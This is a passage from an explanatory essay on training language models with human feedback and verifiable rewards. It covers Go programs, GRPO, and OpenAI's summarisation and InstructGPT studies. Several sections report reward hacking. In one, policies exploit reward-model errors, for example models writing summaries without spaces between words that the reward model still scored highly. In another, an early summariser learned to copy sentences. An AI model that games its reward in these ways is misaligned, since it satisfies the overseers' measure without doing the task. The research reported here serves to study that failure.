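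Karpathy expects this to fail for two reasons. People's impressions of a position may be misleading, since the goal is to win, not to reach attractive positions. Worse, the program would soon discover strange positions that the reward model overrates because nothing similar appeared in its training data. He says the same happens with language models, which may start answering prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model scores it highly. Developers therefore stop RLHF after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network went through 700,000 updates in its three-day run.

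Gao and colleagues' measurements of overoptimisation support the second reason. But Karpathy's conclusion that the Go program would have led nowhere interesting is a prediction, and the history of chess programs suggests that he may be too pessimistic. Before AlphaZero, the strongest chess programs judged positions with formulas human experts wrote and adjusted over decades. These formulas were much cruder than a grandmaster's judgement, yet the programs beat grandmasters by applying them many moves ahead. Looking ahead can make positions easier to judge, because the loss of a queen in six moves is hard to see now but obvious on the board after it has happened.

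Human opinions about positions can therefore produce superhuman play when a program combines them with enough search. Go is less encouraging, because nobody managed to write a good enough formula for judging its positions. A reward model trained on comparisons might have captured some of what experts couldn't put into a formula, but it would also have copied their shared mistakes.

### Judging the move and judging the result

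David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, extended the criticism in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that when people rate an action before seeing its consequences, their judgement limits how well the system can perform, because it can't discover a better strategy if the raters don't appreciate it. The Decoder notes that their view is similar to Karpathy's.

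Experts comparing the position after move 37 with the position after a conventional move might well have preferred the conventional one, and training on their choices would then have made move 37 even rarer. Experts can recognise good moves they would never have thought of, so their own skill at choosing moves doesn't strictly limit what training can achieve. But training can't favour a move that they consistently mark down.

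Someone who can't judge a move can still judge who won. If the same experts had waited until the end of each game and chosen the winner, they would have given exactly the reward that AlphaGo received, and it wouldn't matter that a person supplied it. Silver and Sutton's criticism allows for this, since it concerns people who judge actions without seeing their results.

People can even help train a program without judging anything. Suppose a Go program learns only from games against human opponents of every level. It would learn to exploit their weaknesses, perhaps with strategies none of them had imagined. It would learn this from the games they lost, regardless of what they thought of its moves.

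In RLHF, people sometimes judge results. The office staff taste the coffee, so an odd combination of settings wins if the coffee is good. They would probably reject that combination if they compared lists of settings instead. Labellers also judge results when they compare backflips or short summaries, since they can see nearly everything that matters about them.

In other cases, RLHF labellers judge moves rather than outcomes. A labeller who compares two pieces of business advice chooses before anyone has followed either one. A labeller who reads a program without running it is guessing whether it works. The Atari contractors who cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring were also judging moves. On the same task, a labeller may judge a move or an outcome, depending on when she gives her verdict.

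Waiting for results isn't always possible or helpful. It may take years to see whether business advice worked, and by then luck and other decisions will have affected the outcome. In Enduro, the contractors' judgements of short clips worked better than the real score, which gave an untrained program almost nothing to learn from.

Judging moves also works well when the judge is much better than the learner. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) taught a language model Go with help from KataGo, a strong Go program. The model first learned from 10 million positions analysed by KataGo, along with game commentary and examples of reasoning about mathematics and code. In reinforcement learning, it then earned up to 1 point for choosing KataGo's top-ranked move, up to 0.8 for the second or third, up to 0.6 for the fourth to tenth, and 0.1 for any other move in the right format.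 For moves in the top ten, a wrong estimate of the chance of winning could reduce the reward by up to 0.1. Those ranked below first could lose up to another 0.2, depending on how much lower KataGo rated their chance of winning.

The smaller of the two resulting models chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.1% of test positions, compared with 1.4% for the model it started from and 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested. Ma and colleagues report that their model plays about as well as human professionals. But a model trained this way is never rewarded for correcting KataGo's mistakes, so those mistakes limit it just as a human judge's would.

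### Rewards that a program can check

A *verifiable reward* is one that a reliable automatic check can compute. A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. People don't have to judge which answer looks better, and there is no reward model with errors that training could exploit.

Karpathy wrote in his August 2024 post that nobody had convincingly used this kind of reinforcement learning on a language model at scale in an open domain. The following month, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and described how it had trained the model with verifiable rewards. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* now lists verifiable rewards beside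 RLHF as a stage of training.

DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero, which went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. It became much better at mathematics and learned to write long chains of reasoning, though these were often hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, R1-Zero had already been pretrained on a vast amount of mathematics written by people.

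DeepSeek's algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

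Training on problems with checkable answers is closer to AlphaGo than RLHF is, because the reward depends on whether the result is correct rather than on anyone's taste. But unlike AlphaGo's opponents in self-play, a problem set doesn't get harder as the model improves unless someone adds harder problems. Tests can also miss bugs in a program, and a model can reach a correct answer through wrong reasoning.

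Many of the tasks people give language models also have no verifiable reward. Karpathy asks how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. RLHF was developed largely for such tasks, so success in mathematics doesn't establish what RLHF can achieve on them.

### New solutions or likelier ones

Researchers disagree about whether training with verifiable rewards teaches language models to solve new problems or only makes them more consistent on problems they could already sometimes solve. The starting model limits what training can find, but it isn't clear how much in practice.

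In 2025, Yue and colleagues tested this by giving each model many attempts at a problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their starting models when each had one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made existing solutions more probable, and that the trained models had even lost some of them.

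A made-up example shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and B almost never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16% to about 48%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only A.

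AlphaGo's developers had seen something similar. Their self-play network played better on its own, but the search worked better when the imitation network suggested which moves to explore. In both cases, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt and made the others less varied.

One objection to counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds is that the model may have guessed. In some mathematics competitions, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues also found the pattern on programming tasks, where a random guess is unlikely to pass the tests.

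*ProRL*, a 2025 study by researchers at Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. They periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy, so that the KL penalty no longer kept the policy close to the original model. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model had been weakest.

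The two findings are compatible. Short training on familiar kinds of problems may mainly improve what a model can already do, while longer training on unfamiliar ones may build up new methods in small steps. Also, if a model fails every attempt at a problem, that doesn't prove it couldn't have produced a solution, since it may do so only very rarely.

By a strict standard, even move 37 wasn't new. The imitation network gave it a probability of one in ten thousand, so a set of 30,000 samples would include it at least once about 95% of the time. Recognising that it was good was the difficult part. When a language model works on a maths problem with a known answer, its attempts can be checked against that answer. But on an open question, a brilliant answer that appears once in ten thousand attempts is useless unless someone can recognise it.

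A small experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can add little once a model has been trained on good demonstrations. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) asked a model to work out why a job for training AI models was failing. A program checked each part of the answer. On the harder of their two main tests, the model's average score rose from 31 to 83 out of 100 after supervised fine-tuning on 1,200 correct answers.

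They then added 60 steps of GRPO. On the problem types they expected to benefit most, the score rose by 0.22 points, which could be chance. On a second test, with new wording and variations, it rose by 0.33 points, just enough to rule out chance by the usual standard. Reinforcement learning without the demonstrations did far worse, raising the first score only from 31 to about 33.

Sagtani and Garg offer an explanation based on how GRPO works. After supervised fine-tuning, the model tended to repeat its remaining mistakes. On 95 of the 160 first-test problems it hadn't fully mastered, three separate attempts earned identical scores. GRPO learns by comparing rewards within a group of answers, so it can't learn from a group whose rewards are all the same.

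The experiment used one fairly small model, one training run and less than $10 of computing, so longer training might have had a larger effect. Its demonstrations were perfect because the program that generated the problems also produced the answers. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to tasks nobody can demonstrate. For tasks that people can demonstrate well, though, it is a reason to collect demonstrations first.

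### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

Even an exact reward doesn't guarantee good play in every position. Human players learn early about *ladders*, which are sequences of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them long after many subtler ideas.

Later programs had more serious gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which had learned mainly through self-play. Their program didn't play Go especially well, but it often won by steering KataGo into unusual positions that KataGo badly misjudged. In one of these, KataGo built a large ring of stones and rated it as safe when the opponent was about to capture it. A strong amateur later learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

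KataGo's reward penalized the mistake, since losing the ring of stones also loses the game. But a program can't play out every possible game before choosing a move, so it relies on a network's estimate of who is winning. That network was trained on positions from a strong program's games against itself, which rarely included such rings. An opponent trained against the network can search for its errors, much as a policy finds errors in a reward model.

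Researchers tried several defences, including adding the attack to the training games. The defences worked better against attacks the researchers had prepared for, but newly trained opponents could still win.

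## Summarisation: models preferred to human-written examples

Summarising text has no verifiable reward, so anyone training a model to do it has to rely on people's opinions. The discussion site Reddit provides human-written summaries for comparison, because many users end a long post with a very short summary marked TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read". OpenAI researchers trained models on these posts in two projects, published in 2019 and 2020. Labellers in both projects preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones, but in 2019 the preference was a sign that something had gone wrong.

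### A model that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Workers at a labelling company picked the best of four summaries, and the main models learned from 60,000 of these choices. The researchers then compared the results by majority vote among three labellers.

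| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF model beat the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text beat the human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| RLHF model beat the first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

Ziegler and colleagues found the first row worrying because of the results in the other two. Labellers also preferred the opening three sentences to nearly every human summary, and slightly preferred them to the model's summaries. The model had learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. The researchers call such models "smart copiers" because they chose which sentences to copy. If a post opened with "hi" or "okay", for example, the model almost never started there. But GPT-2 had also skipped such openings before any training on human choices, so the labellers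 may not have taught it this.

Copying text is an easy way to keep a summary accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model for statements that the original didn't support. They found none in 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human summaries. The imitation model used more of its own wording, but it often swapped people's names or joined sentences in ways that made them false. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but hadn't mentioned copying, so the labellers had good reason to prefer copied text to a bad paraphrase.

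That reason doesn't explain why labellers also chose it over human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers used copying as a shortcut for judging summaries. A labeller can spot a copied sentence much faster than they can decide whether a paraphrase is faithful. On Reddit posts, labellers picked the same summary as the researchers 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

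The team noticed too late because it collected the data during training. Labellers judged the current policy's summaries, and the reward model kept learning from their answers. In the Atari experiments, this kind of continuous feedback had stopped policies from exploiting loopholes. Here it also meant that by the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's choices.

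The same method worked better for style. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to continue passages from books more cheerfully or more descriptively. After training on 5,000 choices, labellers preferred the new models' continuations to the original model's in 88% and 86% of cases, and collecting up to 20,000 choices made little difference. Labellers can tell whether a sentence is cheerful from the sentence alone, but to judge a summary properly they must also read the original, which they are tempted to skip when hurried.

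### Managing the labellers differently

Several of the same researchers ran the 2020 project. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check the answers before using them. They trained and tested the labellers, ran a shared chat room, held office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a labeller on a video call. They paid labellers by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing.

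The researchers also checked whether the labellers' standards changed. Most batches included comparisons between the posters' summaries and those of a model trained only to imitate them. A change in how often labellers preferred one to the other would probably have meant that their standards had shifted, but the preference stayed roughly constant.

Labellers had to judge how well a summary would serve someone who couldn't see the post. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, purpose, brevity and style.

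The trained labellers gave simple extracts from Reddit posts poor marks, although the 2019 labellers had preferred such extracts to the posters' summaries 97% of the time. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the 2020 team had removed very short summaries, which were often bad, from the data. But the 2020 models didn't learn to copy either. By one measure, which compares pairs of neighbouring words, 46% of the larger RLHF model's text matched the post, compared with 49% for an imitation-trained model of the same size.

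### The 2020 results

Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept 123,169 that included the poster's own summary of 24 to 48 tokens. Nearly two thirds of these posts were about relationships or dating. The researchers first trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate the posters' summaries, then trained them by reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to 64,832 comparisons by labellers. About 28,000 of the comparisons included the poster's own summary, so they provided plenty of direct evidence of what labellers preferred to the human examples.

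For the final test, labellers compared each model's summaries with the posters' summaries of the same posts.

| Model | Training | Labellers preferred the model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| About 13 billion parameters | Imitation | 43% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | RLHF | 61% |
| 6.7 billion parameters | RLHF | about 70% |

A model trained only to imitate therefore did worse despite being ten times larger. In this test all the models picked their most probable next token at every step. This low-temperature setting let small chess models outplay the people they had learned from, but here the imitator's summaries were still worse than the posters', and the models surpassed their examples only when they were also trained with human comparisons.

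Part of the RLHF models' lead came from length. They had learned to write close to the 48-token limit, and longer summaries can include more of the story. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts which of two summaries wins from who wrote each one and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to calculate how often the model would win if the lengths were equal. The larger model's win rate fell from about 70% to about 65%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, its lead fell from 0.85 points to 0.62, so length accounts for roughly a quarter of the lead.

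The correction assumes that extra length helps every writer equally. When the researchers looked at each summary length separately, the larger RLHF model still beat the posters throughout the range. The correction may also penalise length too heavily, since using the available space to tell the reader more is arguably part of summarising well.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage (how much of the important information a summary includes), accuracy, coherence and overall quality. They gave the top overall score to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries, 23% of the posters' own and 20% of those from an imitation-trained model of the same size. RLHF improved on imitation in all four ratings, most clearly in coverage. Labellers in this study seem to have mostly rewarded completeness, whereas Bowman describes models trained this way as doing such tasks more accurately than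 people.

### Two examples

One post in the paper is by a 20-year-old man about to go on his first ever date. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. He met his date at a festival a few days ago, and tomorrow they will cycle to the beach. He is nervous and excited, and wants to know what to bring and what to do there.

In his own summary, he describes a first date after three years in a relationship, says he is terrified, and asks what to bring and do. A reader who saw only this would probably think he had just come out of a long relationship and was dating again. In the imitation-trained model's summary, he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks the same questions. In the RLHF model's summary, he is going on his first ever date tomorrow, and the two of them will cycle to the beach. He asks for tips on what to do and bring, and says he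 is a bit nervous and excited.

The RLHF summary is the clearest, though it leaves out how recently the two met and includes an unnecessary "Thanks!". The researchers chose this post because it was short, so it illustrates the kind of difference labellers saw but not how common it was. It also suggests how a model could describe a person's life better than he does himself. Because he knows the whole story, he may not notice that his summary is misleading.

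Labellers can also prefer a more complete summary even when it is inaccurate. In another example, a woman writes that she is about to shop for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. Her own mother left when she was 14, and she worries that she will burst into tears and cause offence. She is also struggling to organise her bridesmaids. One summary says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party can get things done. The researchers consider this inaccurate because she never expresses doubt about trying on dresses. The other summary is accurate but mentions only the tears and the mother-in-law, so it misses much of the post. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

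The researchers picked this pair from ten that had divided labellers, to show how accuracy and coverage can conflict. A reward model trained on many such choices would learn to favour summaries that cover more, even if they are slightly inaccurate.

### From Reddit to the news

Stiennon and colleagues then had their Reddit-trained models summarise news articles without further training. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The table also includes T5, a larger model fine-tuned on news summaries.

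| Summary | Average length in characters | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, trained on Reddit (6.7 billion) | 127 | 4.41 |
| RLHF, trained on Reddit (6.7 billion) | 175 | 5.25 |
| Imitation, trained on news (6.7 billion) | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The RLHF model's summaries scored nearly as high as the human-written ones, though they were little more than half as long. Among its own summaries, each additional 100 characters went with a score about 0.9 points higher, so it might have scored higher still by writing more. The Reddit model trained by imitation scored much lower, slightly below a model that had only been pretrained and shown a few examples. The RLHF model had evidently learned something from the comparisons that was useful beyond Reddit, whereas the imitation model had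 learned something closer to how Reddit users write.

The researchers reviewed 143 of the comparisons to check whether these labellers were also biased towards copied text, as the last row might suggest. They concluded that the labellers' judgements were reasonable and that the human summaries were poor references. In 20 of the comparisons, labellers had scored the article's first three sentences at least three points above the human summary. Of those 20 human summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The human summaries were the bullet-point highlights that news sites print alongside a story, for readers who have already seen the headline.

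### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether the reward model could detect small changes that altered a summary's meaning. It should have failed to do so if the models had won by exploiting some crude rule. Labellers improved existing summaries with as few changes as possible. Other labellers, who didn't know which version had been edited, preferred the edited one about 85% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher about 83% of the time.

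One edit changed a summary from saying that the writer doesn't like a girl to saying that he still likes her. The reward rose by 0.64 points, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 65% of people would prefer the corrected version. The reward model misjudged some such edits. In another summary, someone smashes the writer's phone after seeing a picture of his tarantula, and he concludes that he has lost a good friend. A labeller changed "friend" to "phone", but the reward fell by 0.64.

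The researchers also swapped who did what to whom in a summary. The larger reward model scored the original above the swapped version 97% of the time. It did less well when they shuffled the first three sentences of a post, scoring the correct order higher only about three quarters of the time.

The reward model's bias towards length made it undervalue edits that shortened a summary, but it judged other edits well. When the improved version was longer, the larger reward model chose it 89% of the time, as often as people did. A policy trained on this reward model would therefore tend to write somewhat longer summaries than the labellers wanted, which is another reason to correct the results for length.

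The larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time on news articles, which it had never seen in training. This was nearly as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, gaining five points from more comparisons alone would take about 23 times as many.

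Before this work, researchers usually scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures their overlap with human-written ones. When two summaries came from an imitation-trained model, the one labellers preferred had the higher ROUGE score 57% of the time. When both came from the RLHF model, ROUGE did no better than chance, while the reward model still predicted the labellers' choice 62% of the time. The RLHF models even got slightly lower ROUGE scores than the imitation-trained ones. Because ROUGE measures similarity to the human example, a summary that improves on the example doesn't score higher for it and may score lower.

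### How good the human summaries were

The 2020 result concerns a task people can already demonstrate, writing short summaries of Reddit posts. It tests whether training on comparisons can produce better summaries than the demonstrations the model learned from, and the answer depends on how good those demonstrations were.

The posters wrote their summaries casually, without pay, instructions or feedback. They also wrote for people who had the full post in front of them, whereas the labellers judged how well a summary worked alone. The labellers gave 77% of the posters' summaries less than the top score. Nobody asked the trained labellers to write summaries, so the study can't show whether the models would have beaten a careful writer who knew the criteria.

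A 65% win rate is also consistent with many people writing better summaries than the model. If the model always wrote at the same level and labellers always chose the better summary, that rate would mean that 35% of posters write better than the model. Real labellers make mistakes, which pull win rates towards 50%, so the model could rank higher than this. Even so, beating a typical poster is much easier than beating the best ones.

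Another problem is that the RLHF models had more human help than the imitation-trained ones. Both learned from the same posts, but the RLHF models also learned from 64,832 judgements, which took trained labellers thousands of hours. In a fair comparison, labellers would have spent as many hours writing excellent summaries for another model to imitate. At five minutes each, they could write 36,000 summaries in 3,000 hours. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they left this test out because it would have cost too much. They still expect learning from judgements to work better than imitation on tasks where good demonstrations take a lot of skill or time, but a 40-word summary of a Reddit post takes little skill or time.

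The study therefore shows that adding careful comparisons to casual demonstrations produces a model that writes better summaries than the demonstrations. It does not show how much of the improvement came from using comparisons instead of demonstrations, and how much came from using trained labellers' standards instead of Reddit users'.

### A general-purpose model on the same posts

InstructGPT is OpenAI's name for a family of models trained to follow all kinds of instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs with RLHF, but according to OpenAI's index of its models, the versions it offered to outside users in early 2022 were trained to imitate demonstrations and highly rated outputs, without reinforcement learning. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, asked the largest of these public versions to summarise Reddit posts from the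 2020 dataset. Its summaries beat the human ones, again written by the posters themselves, only 35% of the time.

The two tests differed in several ways that may explain the apparent contradiction with the 2020 result. The 2020 models were trained on this one task, using comparisons made by its own criteria, while InstructGPT was given only a written request for an excellent summary. Scheurer and colleagues also cut InstructGPT's output off at 48 tokens and deleted any unfinished last sentence, so a summary that ran slightly too long could lose much of its content. The test was also small, with one of the researchers judging all 100 posts and a standard error of about 5 percentage points. In a related test, two other researchers also preferred the posters' summaries to InstructGPT's, which won 39% of the time.

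Even with these reservations, the result shows that the posters' summaries weren't a trivial baseline, since a much larger model trained to follow instructions in general could still do worse. But that model was trained by imitation, so the result isn't evidence against RLHF.

The 2022 study mainly aimed to test a richer kind of feedback than comparisons, which don't identify what is wrong with a summary. Scheurer and colleagues wrote comments on 100 of InstructGPT's summaries, explaining for instance that one should mention how long a couple had been together. InstructGPT then wrote 20 revised versions of each summary. A program picked the version closest in meaning to the comment, because such comments often describe what a better summary would contain. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, the model that InstructGPT is based on, to imitate the 100 chosen revisions.

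The resulting model beat the posters' summaries 51% of the time, while a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries beat them 44% of the time. Compared directly, the model trained on revisions beat the other 57% of the time. With a standard error of about 5 percentage points, differences this small could be due to chance. The experiment still bears on the comparison that the 2020 team couldn't afford. Imitating just 100 improved examples was enough to match the posters, which suggests that a model trained on thousands of excellent demonstrations might have been a strong rival to RLHF. However, GPT-3 is more than ten times the size of the largest imitator in the 2020 study, so the examples don't fully explain the result.

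### Repeating the experiment

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the 2020 experiment with the same data but a different family of models, Pythia. They had to work out more than 20 practical details. For example, the reward model's score is only meaningful if a summary has a proper ending, so they gave every summary without one a fixed reward of −1.

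Larger models again produced better summaries, and the best one, with 6.9 billion parameters, beat the posters' summaries nearly 80% of the time. But GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, judged these comparisons, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the 70% from human labellers. One change to the training made the summaries shorter and also lowered their win rate, which suggests that GPT-3.5 favours longer summaries.

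The replication also shows that the same method can easily fail. Huang and colleagues trained models of each size four times, with different random starting points. Two of the smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, moved very far from their reference model and earned higher rewards than the others. Yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the posters' less than 20% of the time. These models had started leaving out the spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". A person would spot this at once, but the reward model, which had learned from ordinary summaries, scored it highly.

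The smaller reward models also predicted human preferences less accurately. On new comparisons, the 1-billion-parameter reward models matched the human labellers' choices 63% of the time, and the 6.9-billion-parameter ones 69% of the time. On one batch of comparisons, the smaller models did no better than chance.

A reward model's size seems to matter less when it only has to choose among finished summaries. Swamy and colleagues, using the same Reddit data and family of models, had policies generate many summaries of each post and used reward models of various sizes to select the best. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement. They take this as further support for their view that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, though GPT-4o rather than people again evaluated the results.

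## Following instructions and answering questions

Each summarisation model learned one task. People ask chatbots for many things, such as a story about a bear at the beach or a list of science fiction to read next, and developers can't collect separate comparisons for each. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether one reward model could cover every kind of request in their 2022 study of InstructGPT. By then, similar models trained on the same human data were already the default in the service OpenAI sells to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

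### The InstructGPT study

The researchers hired about 40 labellers through Upwork and Scale AI, two companies that supply contract workers. Applicants took a test in which they flagged offensive or upsetting text, ranked responses to the same prompt and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for people who agreed with them on at least 75% of judgements and whose replies averaged 6 out of 7, though they applied these limits loosely.

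| Stage of training | Prompts | Share written by customers | What labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 12,725 | 11% | One demonstration per prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 80% | A ranking of four to nine responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 100% | Nothing |

Counting every pair within each ranking, the reward model had between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons to learn from, minus ties.

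The 13,000 demonstrations took less writing than one might expect, because many were short or came from templates. Labellers also wrote most of the prompts, and half of the demonstrations for those prompts were 18 tokens or shorter. For a template, a labeller might write an instruction to mark tweets as positive or negative, with several solved examples. The researchers then made several training items from it by changing which examples appeared in the prompt.

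In the main test, labellers compared the models' responses to prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training prompts. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the pretrained GPT-3 85% of the time, though both had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

GPT-3 is easy to beat at following instructions because nobody had trained it to do so. To give it a better chance, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would steer it towards following them. They used the text that scored best with the reward model. The largest InstructGPT model still beat GPT-3 71% of the time.

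The result didn't depend on which people supplied the training data. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The researchers also divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of labellers in the group left out 69.6% of the time. But all the labellers came from the same two suppliers, and the researchers warn that a group this small can't represent everyone who uses the language models.

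### What comparisons added to demonstrations

InstructGPT learned from demonstrations as well as comparisons, so its win over GPT-3 doesn't show how much the comparisons contributed. The researchers therefore also tested it against a model of the same size trained only on the demonstrations, which it beat 73% of the time.

The demonstrations had already made GPT-3 much better, and the choice of tasks mattered. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations. Academic collections favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification. But classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

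The same point complicates the 73% figure. Customers wrote all the test prompts and four fifths of the comparison prompts, but only a ninth of the demonstration prompts, so the comparison stage gave the model more practice on the kinds of requests in the test. That stage also had more than twice as many prompts, and reinforcement learning used about twelve times as much computing as imitation. But the imitation-trained model also benefited somewhat from the comparisons, because the researchers used the reward model to choose which saved version of it to test.

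As with the summaries, nobody tested what the same labour would have achieved if spent on demonstrations. The 73% therefore measures the value of a whole second stage of training, including the additional prompts, labour and computing.

The results for accuracy were less straightforward than those for overall preference. The table below combines two tests. In the first, labellers checked for invented facts in tasks where customers wanted answers based only on a text they had supplied, such as a summary of an article. In the second, a program graded answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

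| Model | Answers with invented facts | Answers both truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41% | 25% |
| Demonstrations only | 8% | 27% |
| InstructGPT | 17% | 69% |

Ouyang and colleagues emphasise that InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3. Their paper gives a rate of 21% for InstructGPT, combining models of different sizes, while the table in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives 17%. The model trained only on demonstrations had a much lower rate than either figure. Demonstrations removed most of the inventions, and the later training brought some back.

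One possible reason is that the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness during training, but truthfulness above helpfulness in the final tests. The model trained only on demonstrations may also have written shorter answers, which give a model fewer chances to make up information.

On TruthfulQA, nearly all the improvement came after the training on demonstrations. The imitation-trained model gave truthful answers about half the time, but nearly half of those were uninformative. InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative much more often, but the size of the gap depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, the three figures were 24%, 21% and 32%.

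Labellers' preferences may also have made the model hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. It mentioned only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspect the reward model learned to favour hedging.

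### Instructions about code and in French

InstructGPT could also follow some instructions in languages other than English and some about computer code, although labellers had rarely demonstrated or judged such tasks. Over 96% of the training data was in English, and very little of it concerned code. Labellers generally skipped prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, but they sometimes used a translation service for simple prompts in other languages.

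One prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Another prompt contained a short program and a question about what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options without picking one. InstructGPT explained the list's purpose in two sentences, though not quite correctly.

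GPT-3 had already learned French and programming in pretraining, so these examples don't show that RLHF taught the model either one. GPT-3 could do such tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully, and it answered the question about the program roughly half the time even without special wording. OpenAI describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had, since the training used less than 2% as much computing and data as pretraining.

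The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how often it occurred. They report that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. They compared it only with GPT-3 in these examples, so the model trained on demonstrations alone might have done just as well, which would mean that further training on human comparisons added nothing here.

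Training made the model worse at translating French into English, the one foreign-language test that the researchers scored. The score measured how closely a model's translations matched human ones. GPT-3 scored 38.9, the imitation-trained model 36.9 and a model trained with ordinary RLHF 24.2. To limit such losses, the researchers mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The resulting model, InstructGPT, scored 34.3.

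The habit of doing what the prompt asks seems to have spread from English to French. This is useful because developers can't hire people to judge every kind of request in every language. But it's different from learning a skill that neither the labellers nor the pretraining data could supply.

### A test against the demonstrators themselves

All these results compare one model with another, so they can't show whether a model has outdone the people who trained it. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser to answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

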